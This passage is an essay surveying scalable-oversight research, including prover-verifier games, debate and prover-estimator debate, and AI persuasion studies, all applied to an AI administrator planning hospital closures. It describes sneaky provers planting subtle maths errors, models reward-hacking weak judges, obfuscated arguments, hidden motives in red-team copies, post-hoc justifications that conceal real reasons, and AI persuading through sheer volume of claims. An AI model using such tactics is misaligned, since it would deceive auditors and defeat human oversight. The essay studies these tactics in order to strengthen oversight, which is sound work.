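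Engineers already do something like this for narrower systems. Line 14 of the Paris Métro has run without drivers since 1998, and its engineers proved that the safety software meets its specification. They could do this because a train's safety depends largely on things they can list and measure, such as its speed and the position of the train ahead.

Andrew Dickson, a critic of these proposals, argued in 2024 that the method won't give strong guarantees about AI in the physical world. A proof is about symbols, and it applies to the world only as far as its model is accurate. He thinks nobody can model things like the human body accurately enough, or gather enough data about their present state, to prove much about the most serious threats. Supporters can reply that a model doesn't have to predict everything to show that the worst outcomes are very unlikely. It can allow for a wide range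 of outcomes, as engineers do when they design a bridge for heavier traffic than they expect.

That reply seems good for ambulance dispatch but weaker for ten years of hospital care. If the model is cautious enough to include every plausible flu season and nursing shortage, it might be impossible to prove any plan safe, including changing nothing. A model written by people will also leave out whatever only the administrator knows, and a system that searches for plans that score well in the model may find ones that exploit those gaps. If the administrator writes the model instead, people have to judge a model they couldn't have devised.

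## Whether training can make a strong system's answers checkable by a weaker one

Even if nobody can prove that a hospital plan is safe, a government could try to train its AI administrator to write justifications whose mistakes a weaker checker would notice. Researchers have tried this with *prover-verifier games*, in which a strong model, the prover, learns to convince a weaker one, the verifier, while the verifier learns to reject false arguments. Most of the experiments use school mathematics, which is very different from health policy, but they measure how much accuracy a system loses when it has to be checkable and how weak a checker can be before checking fails.

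### A hidden plus sign

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the prover-verifier game. The verifier has to answer a yes-or-no question and earns its reward by answering correctly. The prover is more powerful and earns its reward whenever the verifier answers yes, even if the true answer is no. The two have the same interest when the true answer is yes, but otherwise the prover can only succeed by deceiving the verifier. The verifier therefore has to learn which of the prover's messages it can rely on.

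In one test, a verifier had to decide whether a grid of 100 red and blue squares contained a small blue plus sign. It could examine only part of the grid, but a prover could tell it where to look. The models developed their own code for this. If there was a blue plus, the prover sent its coordinates. If there wasn't, it sent the coordinates of the patch that looked most like one, and the verifier looked there and rejected the claim that the grid contained a plus.

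The researchers then froze the verifier and kept training the prover against it, but the verifier still rejected every false claim. They also tested a verifier that had trained only with a prover rewarded for helping it reach the right answer. When they trained a new prover to deceive this verifier, the verifier accepted every false claim. Its accuracy during training would not have revealed this weakness, because a verifier can do well in training by picking up on some accidental feature of the prover's messages without checking anything.

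The order of play also matters. Anil and colleagues analysed eight versions of the game, which differ in who has to commit to a strategy first and in when the players learn the question. They looked for *equilibria*, meaning situations in which neither player can gain by changing strategy. The equilibria are guaranteed to give a complete and sound way of checking only if the verifier commits first, before it knows the question. The other versions can go wrong in several ways:

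- If the prover commits first, the verifier can adapt to whatever it does, so the prover does best by sending messages that contain no information. Anil and colleagues call this "flood-the-zone", after a strategy for spreading disinformation.
- If the verifier knows the question before it chooses a strategy, it can settle on the right answer to that one question and ignore the prover. It then learns nothing about checking.
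- If both commit at once, the verifier may ignore the prover, which then has no reason to send anything useful.

### Helpful and sneaky provers

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to language models in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). A prover model solved school maths problems and wrote out its working, and a smaller verifier model scored each solution. The prover had to earn high scores in two roles, writing correct solutions as the *helpful prover* and wrong ones as the *sneaky prover*. In the sneaky role, it was told to include a subtle flaw as a "study aid" and not to make the flaw obvious.

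The researchers knew the right answer to every problem. They trained the verifier on half of the problems and the prover on the other half, in rounds:

1. They collected solutions that the prover had written before training and in earlier rounds, half of them correct and half wrong.
2. They trained a fresh copy of the verifier to score correct solutions above wrong ones to the same problem.
3. They gave a fresh copy of the prover new problems and told it at random to be helpful or sneaky. A program checked its final answers.
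4. They rewarded the prover according to its role, its answer and the verifier's score, and stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as highly as the helpful prover's correct ones.
5. They added the new solutions to the verifier's examples and began the next round.

Only the verifier's examples changed from one round to the next.

The reward compares each solution's score with the average for solutions to the same problem. For a solution that scores two points above average, the helpful prover gains two points if the answer is correct and loses two if it is wrong. The sneaky prover's rewards are reversed. In either role, the prover loses one point for a solution that scores below average, whether or not the answer is correct.

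Kirchner and colleagues also tried a reward that put correctness first, with a fixed penalty for any answer that didn't fit the prover's role. It worked less well than the reward they preferred, and they suspect this was because the helpful and sneaky provers drifted into different styles, which let the verifier identify the sneaky one without checking the mathematics. With the preferred reward, a tiny classifier could tell the two provers apart almost perfectly at the end of the first round but did no better than chance by the last.

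### What the equilibrium theorem assumes

Kirchner and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of this game where the verifier commits first, reaching an equilibrium is necessary and sufficient for completeness and soundness. Completeness here means that the helpful prover solves every problem correctly and the verifier gives each of its solutions a score of 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Soundness means that the verifier gives a score of 0 to every wrong solution any prover could write. The theorem assumes that the prover's reward meets two conditions. A solution that fits the prover's role must always earn a higher reward than one that doesn't, whatever their scores, and among solutions that fit the role, a higher score must earn a higher reward.

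The argument for soundness starts from the fact that, at equilibrium, the verifier makes no mistakes about the solutions it receives. If some other wrong solution would score above 0, the sneaky prover could gain by submitting that one instead, so the players would not be in equilibrium.

The theorem allows the prover to be any function from problems to solutions, but a real language model can learn only some of them, and training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. The reward that worked best in practice also violates the first condition, since the helpful prover can get a higher reward for a slightly convincing wrong answer than for an unconvincing right one.

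Another assumption matters more for government. The proof assumes that some verifier can score every solution without error, and Anil and colleagues likewise assume that a complete and sound way of checking exists. So the theorems show that the game favours a good method of checking if the verifier is capable of one. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether a weak checker is capable of one, and only experiments can help answer that question.

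### Forty-five seconds per solution

The OpenAI researchers first trained a prover without a verifier, rewarding it only for correct final answers. It became very accurate, but its solutions grew longer, solved each problem in several ways and eventually became largely unintelligible, although its answers were still right. The researchers then paid people to judge solutions in 45 seconds each, without a calculator or scratch paper. The judges could reliably tell right solutions from wrong ones when the untrained model had written them, but they were slower and less accurate on solutions from later in the training.

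After several rounds of the game, people judged the helpful prover's solutions about as accurately as the untrained model's, though the helpful prover solved many more problems. But it solved fewer than the prover trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the helpful prover's accuracy at 60% and the other's at 80%. Kirchner and colleagues call this kind of loss a *legibility tax*, a term from their co-author Jan Leike.

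Writing for a small model also made the solutions easier for people to judge, even though the human judges took no part in the training. This result surprised the researchers. It is probably the most useful one for a government, because auditors couldn't mark nearly as many examples as training needs.

The sneaky prover improved as well. Its early mistakes were often blatant, such as wrong sums in nearly every line. In a later example, two people are painting rooms with a total area of 1,150 square feet, and a gallon of paint costs $50 and covers 400 square feet. The solution's only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875. It therefore concludes that they need four gallons and owe $100 each, when three gallons are enough and they owe $75 each.

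The researchers report that people became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions from round to round. This evidence is weak because it comes from a pilot study in which ten people saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or tiredness may have affected the results. The main study was much better, with 75 judges, nearly 16,000 judgments and randomly assigned solutions, but it covered only the helpful and correctness-only provers and the untrained model. The researchers also excluded four judges who did no better than chance, and problems for which the models had produced only right or only wrong solutions.

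### How weak the verifier can be

Kirchner and colleagues measured the gap between prover and verifier by the computing power used in their initial training. The game worked when the verifier had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth as much as the prover. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and the prover produced poor solutions padded with repetitive phrases. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read, and the verifier didn't become harder to fool.

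The researchers suggest that a very small verifier may be unable to check the work, while a sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a verifier that resembles it. They can't rule out that better settings would have helped in either case.

Larger verifiers resisted attack better, within the range of sizes that worked. The researchers trained new sneaky provers against them, using three rewards. After the initial round, none of these provers beat a verifier a hundredth of their size, at least within 8,000 training steps. Two of the three could still beat a verifier a thousandth of their size until round 4. The researchers acknowledge that these attacks are far from a complete test, because there is no simple way to tell whether a verifier can resist every prover of the same kind.

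### One model solves, another explains

Kirchner and colleagues thought they might have overestimated the legibility tax, because the prover had to use the same text to work out its answer and to justify it. They suggested using one model to solve the problem and another to rewrite the solution. Kim and Lee, at KAIST in South Korea, have since tried this.

Kim and Lee first train a *solver* only to get answers right. A *translator* then turns the solver's working into a clear solution with the same answer. A sneaky translator, which is given the correct answer so that it can avoid giving it, writes convincing solutions with wrong answers, and the verifier learns to tell the two kinds of solution apart. Kim and Lee also change the definition of completeness. They think it is unnatural to require a checkable model to be right about everything, since a model can make mistakes on some problems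 and still give checkable solutions to the others. Their definition only requires the verifier to accept solutions with right answers.

They tested the models on 1,024 school maths problems:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 9.6% |
| Solver | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | 56.9% |
| Kim and Lee's version of the older game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so the legibility tax almost vanished. But the older method did much worse here than at OpenAI, with a gap of 35 percentage points instead of about 20. Kim and Lee used small open models, a different training algorithm and different instructions. They also didn't let the one-model prover reason before writing its solution, which they say may have been another main cause of its low score.

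There were no tests with people, so the evidence that the solutions became easier for people to check is a set of samples. One of them casts doubt on this. The problem says that a library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and asks for the total. After eight rounds, the faithful translator writes that 42 books went out yesterday and 126 today, then gives the answer 168 without adding the two numbers. The sneaky translator gives the same two steps and the answer 126. The faithful solution therefore leaves out the addition, which is the only step that would show why its answer is right and the other is wrong.

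The 56.9% also counts correct answers whose solutions the verifier would reject. A government that allowed only approved plans would lose any good plan that the translator couldn't make convincing, even if it avoided the legibility tax.

### Checkers facing harder questions

Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, tested weak checkers on harder material, written by models that had not been trained to be checkable. They collected 84,396 pieces of reasoning by 12 open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles, then gave much smaller models the beginning of each piece and let them finish the problem. If the strong model sets out its steps clearly, the small one should often be able to reach the answer from part of the text.

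More accurate models tended to give less helpful reasoning, although the correlation was weak, at −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B was the most accurate, at 81%, but ranked 11th for how much its reasoning helped. Kimi K2 Thinking ranked third for accuracy, at 70%, and first for help, so strong models don't have to be hard to follow. In maths and logic, how much a model's reasoning helped partly predicted how well weak models could verify it, but it was a poorer predictor for questions that depended on facts. The forecast in the hospital plan depends heavily on facts.

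Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, also leave the strong model unchanged and ask how a person should question it. They set aside debate, in which two models argue for opposite answers, because people usually have one model's answer to review. In their procedure, the person picks part of the claim, asks the model for details and checks them. The person rejects the claim if any check fails and accepts it once enough checks have passed.

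This provably limits the chance of ever accepting a false claim, however cleverly the model replies. The proof requires knowing how often a check would miss a false claim and how often the person makes mistakes. More checks make it harder for a false claim to pass, but they also give the person more chances to reject a true one by mistake. A person with limited time therefore has to choose a number of checks that balances these two risks.

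One of their examples is a conference timetable that has to meet 100 requirements. If it breaks only one, a random check has a one in 100 chance of testing that requirement. A reviewer who does 90% of checks correctly would need more than 300 of them to keep the risk of approving the bad timetable below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would be quicker, but that requires a complete list of what makes a timetable acceptable, and nobody has such a list for a hospital plan.

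Zhang and colleagues haven't tested the procedure on people. They tested weaker AI models as checkers, though these models didn't follow the strict rules that the proof requires. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 198 graduate-level science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned it about each answer. Haiku accepted 101 of the 151 answers that were initially right and seven of the 47 that were initially wrong. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer to every question, Haiku accepted 6% of these answers, or 9% when they also told Sonnet that its opponent was a smaller model.

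Haiku did much worse on 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult test. It accepted 25% of Sonnet's right answers and 32% of its wrong ones, so its approval was no evidence that an answer was right. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Haiku may have lacked the knowledge to check difficult claims and challenged only those it partly understood. A human auditor could easily do the same with the hospital file, asking many good questions about ambulance times and few about the statistics behind the forecast.

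Stronger models did better on the same exam. Gemini 3.1 Pro, checking GPT-5.5, accepted 74% of the right answers and 37% of the wrong ones. But a government that approved bad plans at that rate would not be very safe.

Zhang and colleagues themselves ran the tests with deliberately wrong answers. The other runs come from *Trust but Verify* (2026), which also includes instructions for a stricter verifier that challenges by default and accepts an argument only if every part is specific and verifiable. An audit office could adopt that rule, although it would probably reject more good plans.

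### Training an audit office against a red team

A government could play a version of the game before it let an AI administrator close any hospitals. The administrator would be the helpful prover, and the audit office, using people, smaller AI models or both, would be the verifier. A *red team*, meaning a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, would use a copy of the administrator to write false justifications. One round might go like this:

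1. The audit office publishes the evidence it requires and the tests it will run.
2. The administrator and the red team submit files in the same format, and the office doesn't know who wrote which.
3. The office approves or rejects each file.
4. The government tells the office which files were false, and the office changes its tests.
5. The administrator's training rewards sound files that passed, and the red team's training rewards false files that passed.

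This partly answers the complaint that when colleagues plant errors to test auditors, the test covers only errors that people think of. The red team would be as capable as the administrator and would look for whatever the auditors tend to miss.

Some of the details come from the experiments. The office has to publish its requirements first because a prover that moves first can do best by sending nothing informative, which an AI administrator could do with a 10,000-page file. The office should also set the requirements before it knows which plan is coming, because officials who already had the plan for the 12 hospitals could write them to get the verdict they wanted. The files need a common format so that the auditors don't learn to recognise the red team's style. The office shouldn't rely only on a second copy of the administrator to check its work, because the verifier that was as large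 as its prover didn't get harder to fool.

### Policy has no answer key

The comparison starts to fail at the fourth step, because nobody has the right answer for the hospital closures. Kirchner and colleagues had the right answers to their problems and used them to train the verifier, reward the prover and score the human judges.

The red team knows that its own files are false because it put the falsehoods in, but the government doesn't know that the administrator's files are true. An audit office trained on these two sets would learn to distinguish tampered files from untampered ones. If the administrator had honestly overestimated how much surgical teams improve when hospitals merge, its mistaken file would count as a good example.

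The government could train the administrator without knowing the right answers, by rewarding it whenever the office approved its plan. Kirchner and colleagues tested a similar variant, in which the prover's reward was simply the verifier's score. In each round the prover eventually found ways to get high scores with wrong answers, and the researchers stopped when fewer than 20% of its answers were correct. Over several rounds the verifier generally became harder to fool, but only because the researchers could show it which answers had been wrong. In the flawed pilot study, people didn't become significantly better at judging the solutions.

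Expert opinion could replace the answer key, but then the office would learn to approve what experts already believe, and the administrator would learn to write what experts believe. Similarly, the human simulator in the diamond example reports what the guards would conclude.

Some methods check for errors without a reference answer. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026) describes several, including one that compares a model's direct answer with the answer it gets by combining its stated steps. An auditor could similarly ask for a forecast of deaths in the whole region and then, separately, for each district. If the district figures don't add up to the total, at least one of the figures is wrong. Figures that add up may still be wrong, because the administrator could have made the same mistake everywhere. *Detection Is Not Enough* also cites evidence that asking a model to criticise and correct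 its own work doesn't improve its reasoning without outside information about which answers need correcting.

Even an official answer key can be unreliable. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026) points out that what counts as correct in training depends on the program that marks the answers. Rule-based programs can reject a right answer in an unexpected form, and superficial features can sway AI judges.

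Kirchner and colleagues hope that a model trained on many subjects with known answers would also write checkable solutions in subjects without them, but they didn't test this. A government could test it on welfare benefits, where appeal tribunals have already settled many cases. It could train the administrator and the auditors on some kinds of benefit, then test them on a kind they hadn't seen. If the auditors couldn't tell good decisions from bad ones there, it would be unwise to expect them to do so for hospitals. Success would be only weak evidence about hospitals, because benefits decisions apply written rules.

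### An administrator stronger than its red team

Kirchner and colleagues define soundness only for provers of the same kind as the helpful one. An audit office trained against this year's red team might face a more capable administrator next year. The government could repeat the training before each upgrade, but upgrades might come faster than human auditors can learn.

The training also covers only the tricks that the red team discovers. If the office rejected 300 false files in a row, it could be 95% confident that it misses fewer than one in 100, but only for the sort of file that this red team writes. Anil and colleagues note that their own verifier might likewise accept false proofs that are hard to find. An administrator that could spend longer on one important plan than the red team spent on all its practice files might find a trick that the red team missed.

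A red team that uses a copy of the administrator has another weakness. If the administrator had a hidden motive, the copy might share it and hold back its best false arguments for later. Training would make this harder by rewarding the copy for using those arguments, but an office that had never seen them wouldn't know they were missing.

It is also unknown whether human auditors are strong enough for the game to work. Models can be compared on a scale of computing power, and the experiments failed when the verifier had a ten-thousandth of the prover's. Nobody knows where a health economist would fall on that scale, and this probably depends on the subject. With the same prover, Haiku checked answers to science questions fairly well but was useless as a checker on the harder exam.

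### Arguments that played no part in the decision

The solver and translator would suit a government that wants the best plan and a readable case for it. Kirchner and colleagues give another reason to separate the two, warning that training a model's working to look good might encourage it to hide its intentions. A separate translator lets the working stay as it is.

But Kim and Lee count a translation as faithful if its final answer matches the solver's. They told the translator to use the solver's reasoning too, but its reward did not depend on doing so. If the administrator chose the three hospitals because they had the weakest trade unions, a translator could keep the same three closures, write ten pages about surgical teams and still be scored as fully faithful.

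This hardly matters for a maths problem, because nobody cares how the solver found that the library lent 168 books. It does matter for the hospitals, because reviewers can't rank the 15 plans discussed earlier, so a hidden motive could decide which one the residents get. Lazar's objection to arguments written after the fact would also apply to the translator's work.

The government could keep the administrator's original written reasoning and ask a separate team to examine it for improper reasons. *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* warns that such text can omit the factors that produced an answer, so finding no improper reasons in it wouldn't prove there were none. The government would also have to avoid rewarding the administrator for written reasoning that the examiners like, because the administrator might then learn to produce it without changing how it chooses its plans.

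## Whether human checkers can withstand a more persuasive arguer

The people who judged maths solutions in 45 seconds were working on problems with one right answer. Auditors reading the hospital file would have more time but no answer key, and the AI that wrote the file might argue much better than any of them. If it can make a bad plan sound as good as a good one, their approval is very weak evidence that the plan is good.

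### Training that rewards approval

Developers commonly train a language model by rewarding answers that people are likely to rate highly. In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested whether this makes answers better or only more convincing. They gave people between three and ten minutes to judge a model's answers to reading questions and programming tasks. After the training, people approved more of the answers, but the model was right no more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs.

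People also tend to approve of what they already think. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) describes Sharma and colleagues' analysis of ratings Anthropic had collected for training. Raters were more likely to prefer responses that matched the user's beliefs, and training a model to satisfy such preferences sometimes made it less truthful. This is a reason to choose auditors whose views already differ before they read the hospital file, so that no single answer would please them all.

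A weaker AI is no safer as the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model on competition mathematics, rewarding it whenever a smaller model accepted its solution. The smaller model stayed fixed throughout. The stronger model's accuracy on unseen problems rose to 73%, then fell while the judge's approval kept rising. The researchers could see this because they had the correct answers, but a government without them would see only the rising approval.

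### An AI that argues back

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a remedy called *debate*, in which two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers in front of a weaker judge, and each is rewarded for winning. They hoped that lying convincingly would be harder than exposing a lie, because a liar has to keep the whole story consistent while the opponent needs to show the judge only one mistake.

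Suppose the administrator claims that every patient in the town losing its hospital can reach another within 40 minutes. The opposing system replies that this is false at night. The administrator says its travel model covers nights, and the opposing system answers that the model routes ambulances over a bridge that closes at 10 p.m. The judge can now settle the question by phoning the highways office to check that one fact, without reading the rest of the file.

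Irving and his co-authors proved that, if both debaters play perfectly, a judge with limited computing power can settle much harder problems than she could solve alone. Their result resembles Shamir's, in which a weak checker questions a strong prover, except that in a debate the rival debater chooses the questions.

Early experiments with debate gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates failed to help people answer questions about a long text. In 2023, when debaters could read the text and the judge couldn't, debate worked better than *consultancy*, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Akbir Khan and colleagues used the same arrangement with AI debaters in 2024, and human judges got 88% of the questions right, compared with 60% without help. But in another 2024 study, where judges had everything the debaters had, they didn't consistently do better with debate than alone. Part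 of the earlier success therefore probably came from debaters quoting passages the judge hadn't seen. Auditors would be somewhere in between, since they would have the file but might not get to the relevant page.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the most recent test with people, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people online and asked each to choose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. About half began with a false belief about the subject, for instance that supersonic airliners never existed. Some then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, in which each copy had three turns of at most 100 words. Others questioned a single copy that argued for one of the two statements.

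| | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement from debate was statistically significant, which suggests that people can give up false beliefs. But the readers' final scores were only slightly above the 50% they would have got by guessing. The two groups' final scores differed by nine points, which could be due to chance with fewer than 100 people in each group. The debaters also had no training in how to win. An administrator that had learned from thousands of debates which arguments persuade people would be harder to resist.

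Kenton and colleagues trained debaters, though with an AI judge. One model both wrote solutions and criticized them, and the critic's reward was the share of the judge's votes that the solver lost. The judge stayed reliable for much longer than it had without a critic, and the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% and held up instead of falling. Training on the true answers gave 77.3%, so debate recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost by training without them.

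The method worked only after the researchers limited the length of the critic's objections. In early runs, the critic wrote longer and longer objections and soon won almost every time because length impressed the judge. An audit office using such a critic would reject almost every decision, sound or not. Limits of up to 150 words fixed this, but the researchers point out that a short critique may leave out an explanation the judge needs.

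### A flaw that neither side can find

An honest debater can't win by pointing to the mistake if she doesn't know where it is. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

If somebody multiplies two secret primes to make a 600-digit number, a quick test can show that the result isn't prime, but nobody knows a method that would find its factors in a reasonable time. A dishonest debater says that the number is prime. To support this, she divides all the numbers that could be its smaller factor into ten ranges and claims of each range that it contains no factor. Her opponent has run the test, so he knows that one of the ten claims is false, but he can't tell which. He challenges one at random, and she divides that range into ten more. After three rounds, the chance that his current range contains a factor is about one in 1,000, and nearly 300 rounds remain.

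The judge could settle this case by running the test herself. But Elizabeth Barnes, Christiano and their colleagues found the same problem in 2020 in debates about physics questions. A debater defending a wrong answer could build a long tree of plausible steps, and an opponent who knew the answer was wrong couldn't find the faulty step. Barnes and her colleagues constructed such an argument for every question they had been studying.

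Honest arguments can be long too, and a dishonest opponent can always claim that one contains a mistake somewhere. Whether or not the argument is honest, the judge sees a complicated argument whose individual steps look right when she checks them, and two debaters who disagree about whether to trust the whole. Barnes and her colleagues concluded that people can trust an argument if it is short enough to check completely, or if it would still hold despite several errors. They thought many important decisions cannot be justified in either way.

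The forecast of deaths might depend on 400 assumptions about surgeons, roads and patients. A rival system's own model might predict that the closures will cause deaths, even though the rival can't identify which of the 400 assumptions is wrong. The auditors have no quick test for the forecast, as they do for the number with 600 digits, so they can't easily tell which system to believe.

### Putting a probability on each piece

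Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change the rules so that the opponent no longer has to find the flaw. One AI, the *prover*, argues for an answer. The other, the *estimator*, only says how likely things are. In outline:

1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator states a probability that the claim under debate is true.
2. The prover breaks the claim into a few smaller ones that would together settle it.
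3. The estimator gives probabilities for the smaller claims, including how likely they are to be true or false together.
4. The prover chooses one of them, says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right, and breaks it down in turn.
5. After a fixed number of rounds the claim is small enough for a person to judge.

The prover gains points by correctly predicting whether the estimator's next answers, or finally the person's judgment, will be higher or lower than the earlier probability. The estimator loses whatever the prover gains, and the stakes rise with each round.

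In the example of the 600-digit number, the estimator can say that one of the ten claims is certainly false and that each has a 90% chance of being true. The prover doesn't know where the factor is either, so whichever range she picks is probably free of factors, and the estimator's figure is wrong by only ten points. The error falls to about one point in the next round and a tenth of a point in the round after that. She earns very little, because she would have to locate the flaw herself to show that his doubts are misplaced.

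Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can, on average, beat a prover who defends wrong answers, even if neither can find the error. They also prove that an honest prover can win, but only if it can answer every smaller question correctly and its argument is *stable*. An argument has stability ρ if, whenever each piece is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε.

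Their example is a claim that most studies of a drug show that it works. If two thirds of the studies do, ρ is 4, and a few faulty studies won't overturn the claim. A chain of ten steps that must all be right has a ρ of 10, since a 1% doubt about each step can add up to a 10% doubt about the conclusion. An honest argument guarantees the prover an average reward of 1/ρ^(d+1), where *d* is the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is 1/256 for the drug claim and 1/10,000 for the chain. Rewards this small could be hard to distinguish from noise in training.

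The protocol may reject a correct argument if the argument isn't stable, so it stays sound but gives up some completeness. It might accept a case for the closures that rested on dozens of earlier hospital mergers, most of them successful, but it probably wouldn't accept one that needed ten delicate predictions to all hold. The administrator's cleverest plans may well depend on arguments of the second kind.

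The method also takes a lot of computation. The proof's limit on the estimator's work includes a factor of 2^(3q), where *q* is the number of pieces in each round, which is 512 for three pieces and about a billion for ten. The last step still relies on a person to judge one small claim correctly. An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, caused by its definition of stability. Three of its authors found and corrected the error, and the current version dates from July 2026. The result is mathematics about idealised debaters, and it doesn't yet show that real models would learn to play this way or that people could follow them.

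### More claims than anyone can check

A person judging a single small claim may still face a very persuasive arguer. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 typed conversations. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a political proposal from 0 to 100 before and after talking to an AI or a human persuader.

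The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the issues, researched them in advance and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved people's ratings by 8.3 points compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems beat the debaters by 4.6 points. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place, but this didn't significantly improve their results. In the fourth experiment, people could give away part of a £1 payment. AI raised donations to Save the Children by 21 pence on average, while professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

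The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to a human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made in a conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the persuaders, more claims went with more persuasion, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Whether people thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to whether it had.

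Unlike auditors, these people weren't paid to find mistakes, and their conversations lasted only about 14 minutes. Some of the opinions they changed were about values, where there may be no error to catch. The AI's effect also shrank from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted people again five to ten months later. That is somewhat reassuring for elections, but much less so for audits, because an auditor may approve a hospital closure and the hospital may shut before the effect fades.

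Still, the experiments give a good reason not to let auditors discuss a plan with the administrator in live chat. A government could require the administrator to answer questions in writing, limit how many new claims each answer may add, and give auditors time to check them before the next exchange. Kenton and colleagues came to a similar rule in a different way, when they had to limit how much their critic could write. Both results suggest that a weak judge does worse when either side can write as much as it likes.

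### Explanations that invite trust

Vredenburgh worried about illusory understanding in *The Right to Explanation*, and language models make it easier to produce. Relins and Birks (2026) describe the problem in policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*. An AI system's summary of the risk a person poses usually comes with fluent reasons. These reasons often leave out what determined the assessment, so an officer reading them can't tell whether they are its real basis or a plausible story the model wrote afterwards.

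Relins and Birks also argue that language models make human review harder. An older system gave a score, and the officer added what he knew about the situation. A language model writes the analysis itself. To find an error in it, the officer has to work out the right analysis, and if he has time for that he doesn't need the model. Relins and Birks therefore want police forces to stop using general-purpose AI in operations until there are ways to test it for particular tasks.

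This argument doesn't rest on an experiment, and it overlooks cases where checking is much easier than doing. A summary that cites the page for each statement takes less time to check than to write. Finding what the summary left out is harder, since the officer may have to read all the source material.

In 2021 Gagan Bansal and colleagues reported that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's advice whether it was right or wrong. In 2023 Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people relied less on an AI's wrong suggestions when a maze was hard to solve but the explanation made the suggested route easy to check. An explanation seems to help when it gives people something they can easily test, and otherwise it mostly makes the adviser look competent.

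In the hospital case, a map of every journey longer than the legal limit is the useful kind of explanation. Ten well-written pages on why larger surgical teams save lives are much closer to the other kind, even if every sentence is true.

### Residents

Carro's participants most resemble residents who have to judge a technical claim, and a debate helped them more than a single adviser did. Confident participants were also right more often. Among people who had read a debate, including those who later discussed it in groups, 61% were right, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100. Combining the answers into group votes gave the right answer 62.5% of the time, or 65.3% when more confident members' votes counted for more. Discussing the debate afterward did not improve accuracy.

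A residents' jury with these abilities would approve far too many bad forecasts to be the last safeguard. It would do better if it heard a critic as well as the administrator, and its members could vote before talking to one another. The residents could still decide how to weigh deaths against longer journeys, but an AI that can change political opinions could also influence that decision, so they should hear the best case for each option at equal length.

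### Trained auditors

None of these experiments set trained auditors against an AI trying to get a bad plan approved. Knowledge seems to help a little. In Hackenburg's experiments, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew less about an issue and 5.4 among those who knew more, which doesn't suggest that expertise makes anyone immune. The coached debaters are an imperfect comparison for auditors because they were trying to persuade, not to resist persuasion.

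Auditors have advantages that people in a chat lack. They can take months, ask for data and consult someone who has never spoken to the administrator. They could also make their own rough forecast of deaths before opening the file, as Carro's participants recorded their answers before the debate. If the administrator's figure was very different, they would know what to investigate. They would also notice if the administrator's prose had changed their minds without giving them new evidence. Auditors would probably judge the forecast better than the residents could, but there is no evidence about how much better.

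### Auditors with AI help

Auditors could ask another AI to attack the file. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) report in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that model-written critiques have helped people find flaws in summaries and code, though the critics sometimes invent problems. In their own experiments, weaker AI models judged programs and logic puzzles. Adding a critic helped in three of five pairings, cutting the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by seven to ten percentage points, while the judge rejected about as many right answers as before.

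In the other two pairings the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong answers. The judge also checked the answer much less often after seeing a critique, and treated the critic's view as testimony to summarise. Human auditors with a confident AI assistant might do the same. Giving auditors the test with planted errors both with and without the critic would reveal this. Elasky and colleagues found that one critique gave nearly all the benefit and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable, so the help can be brief.

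Debate may not be the best format for the weakest judges. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a procedure in which two AI consultants work through their disagreement step by step, and a third model judges what they agree on. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with this procedure, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. If the administrator is one of the consultants, the other should come from a different developer, since a copy of the administrator might share its errors and motives.

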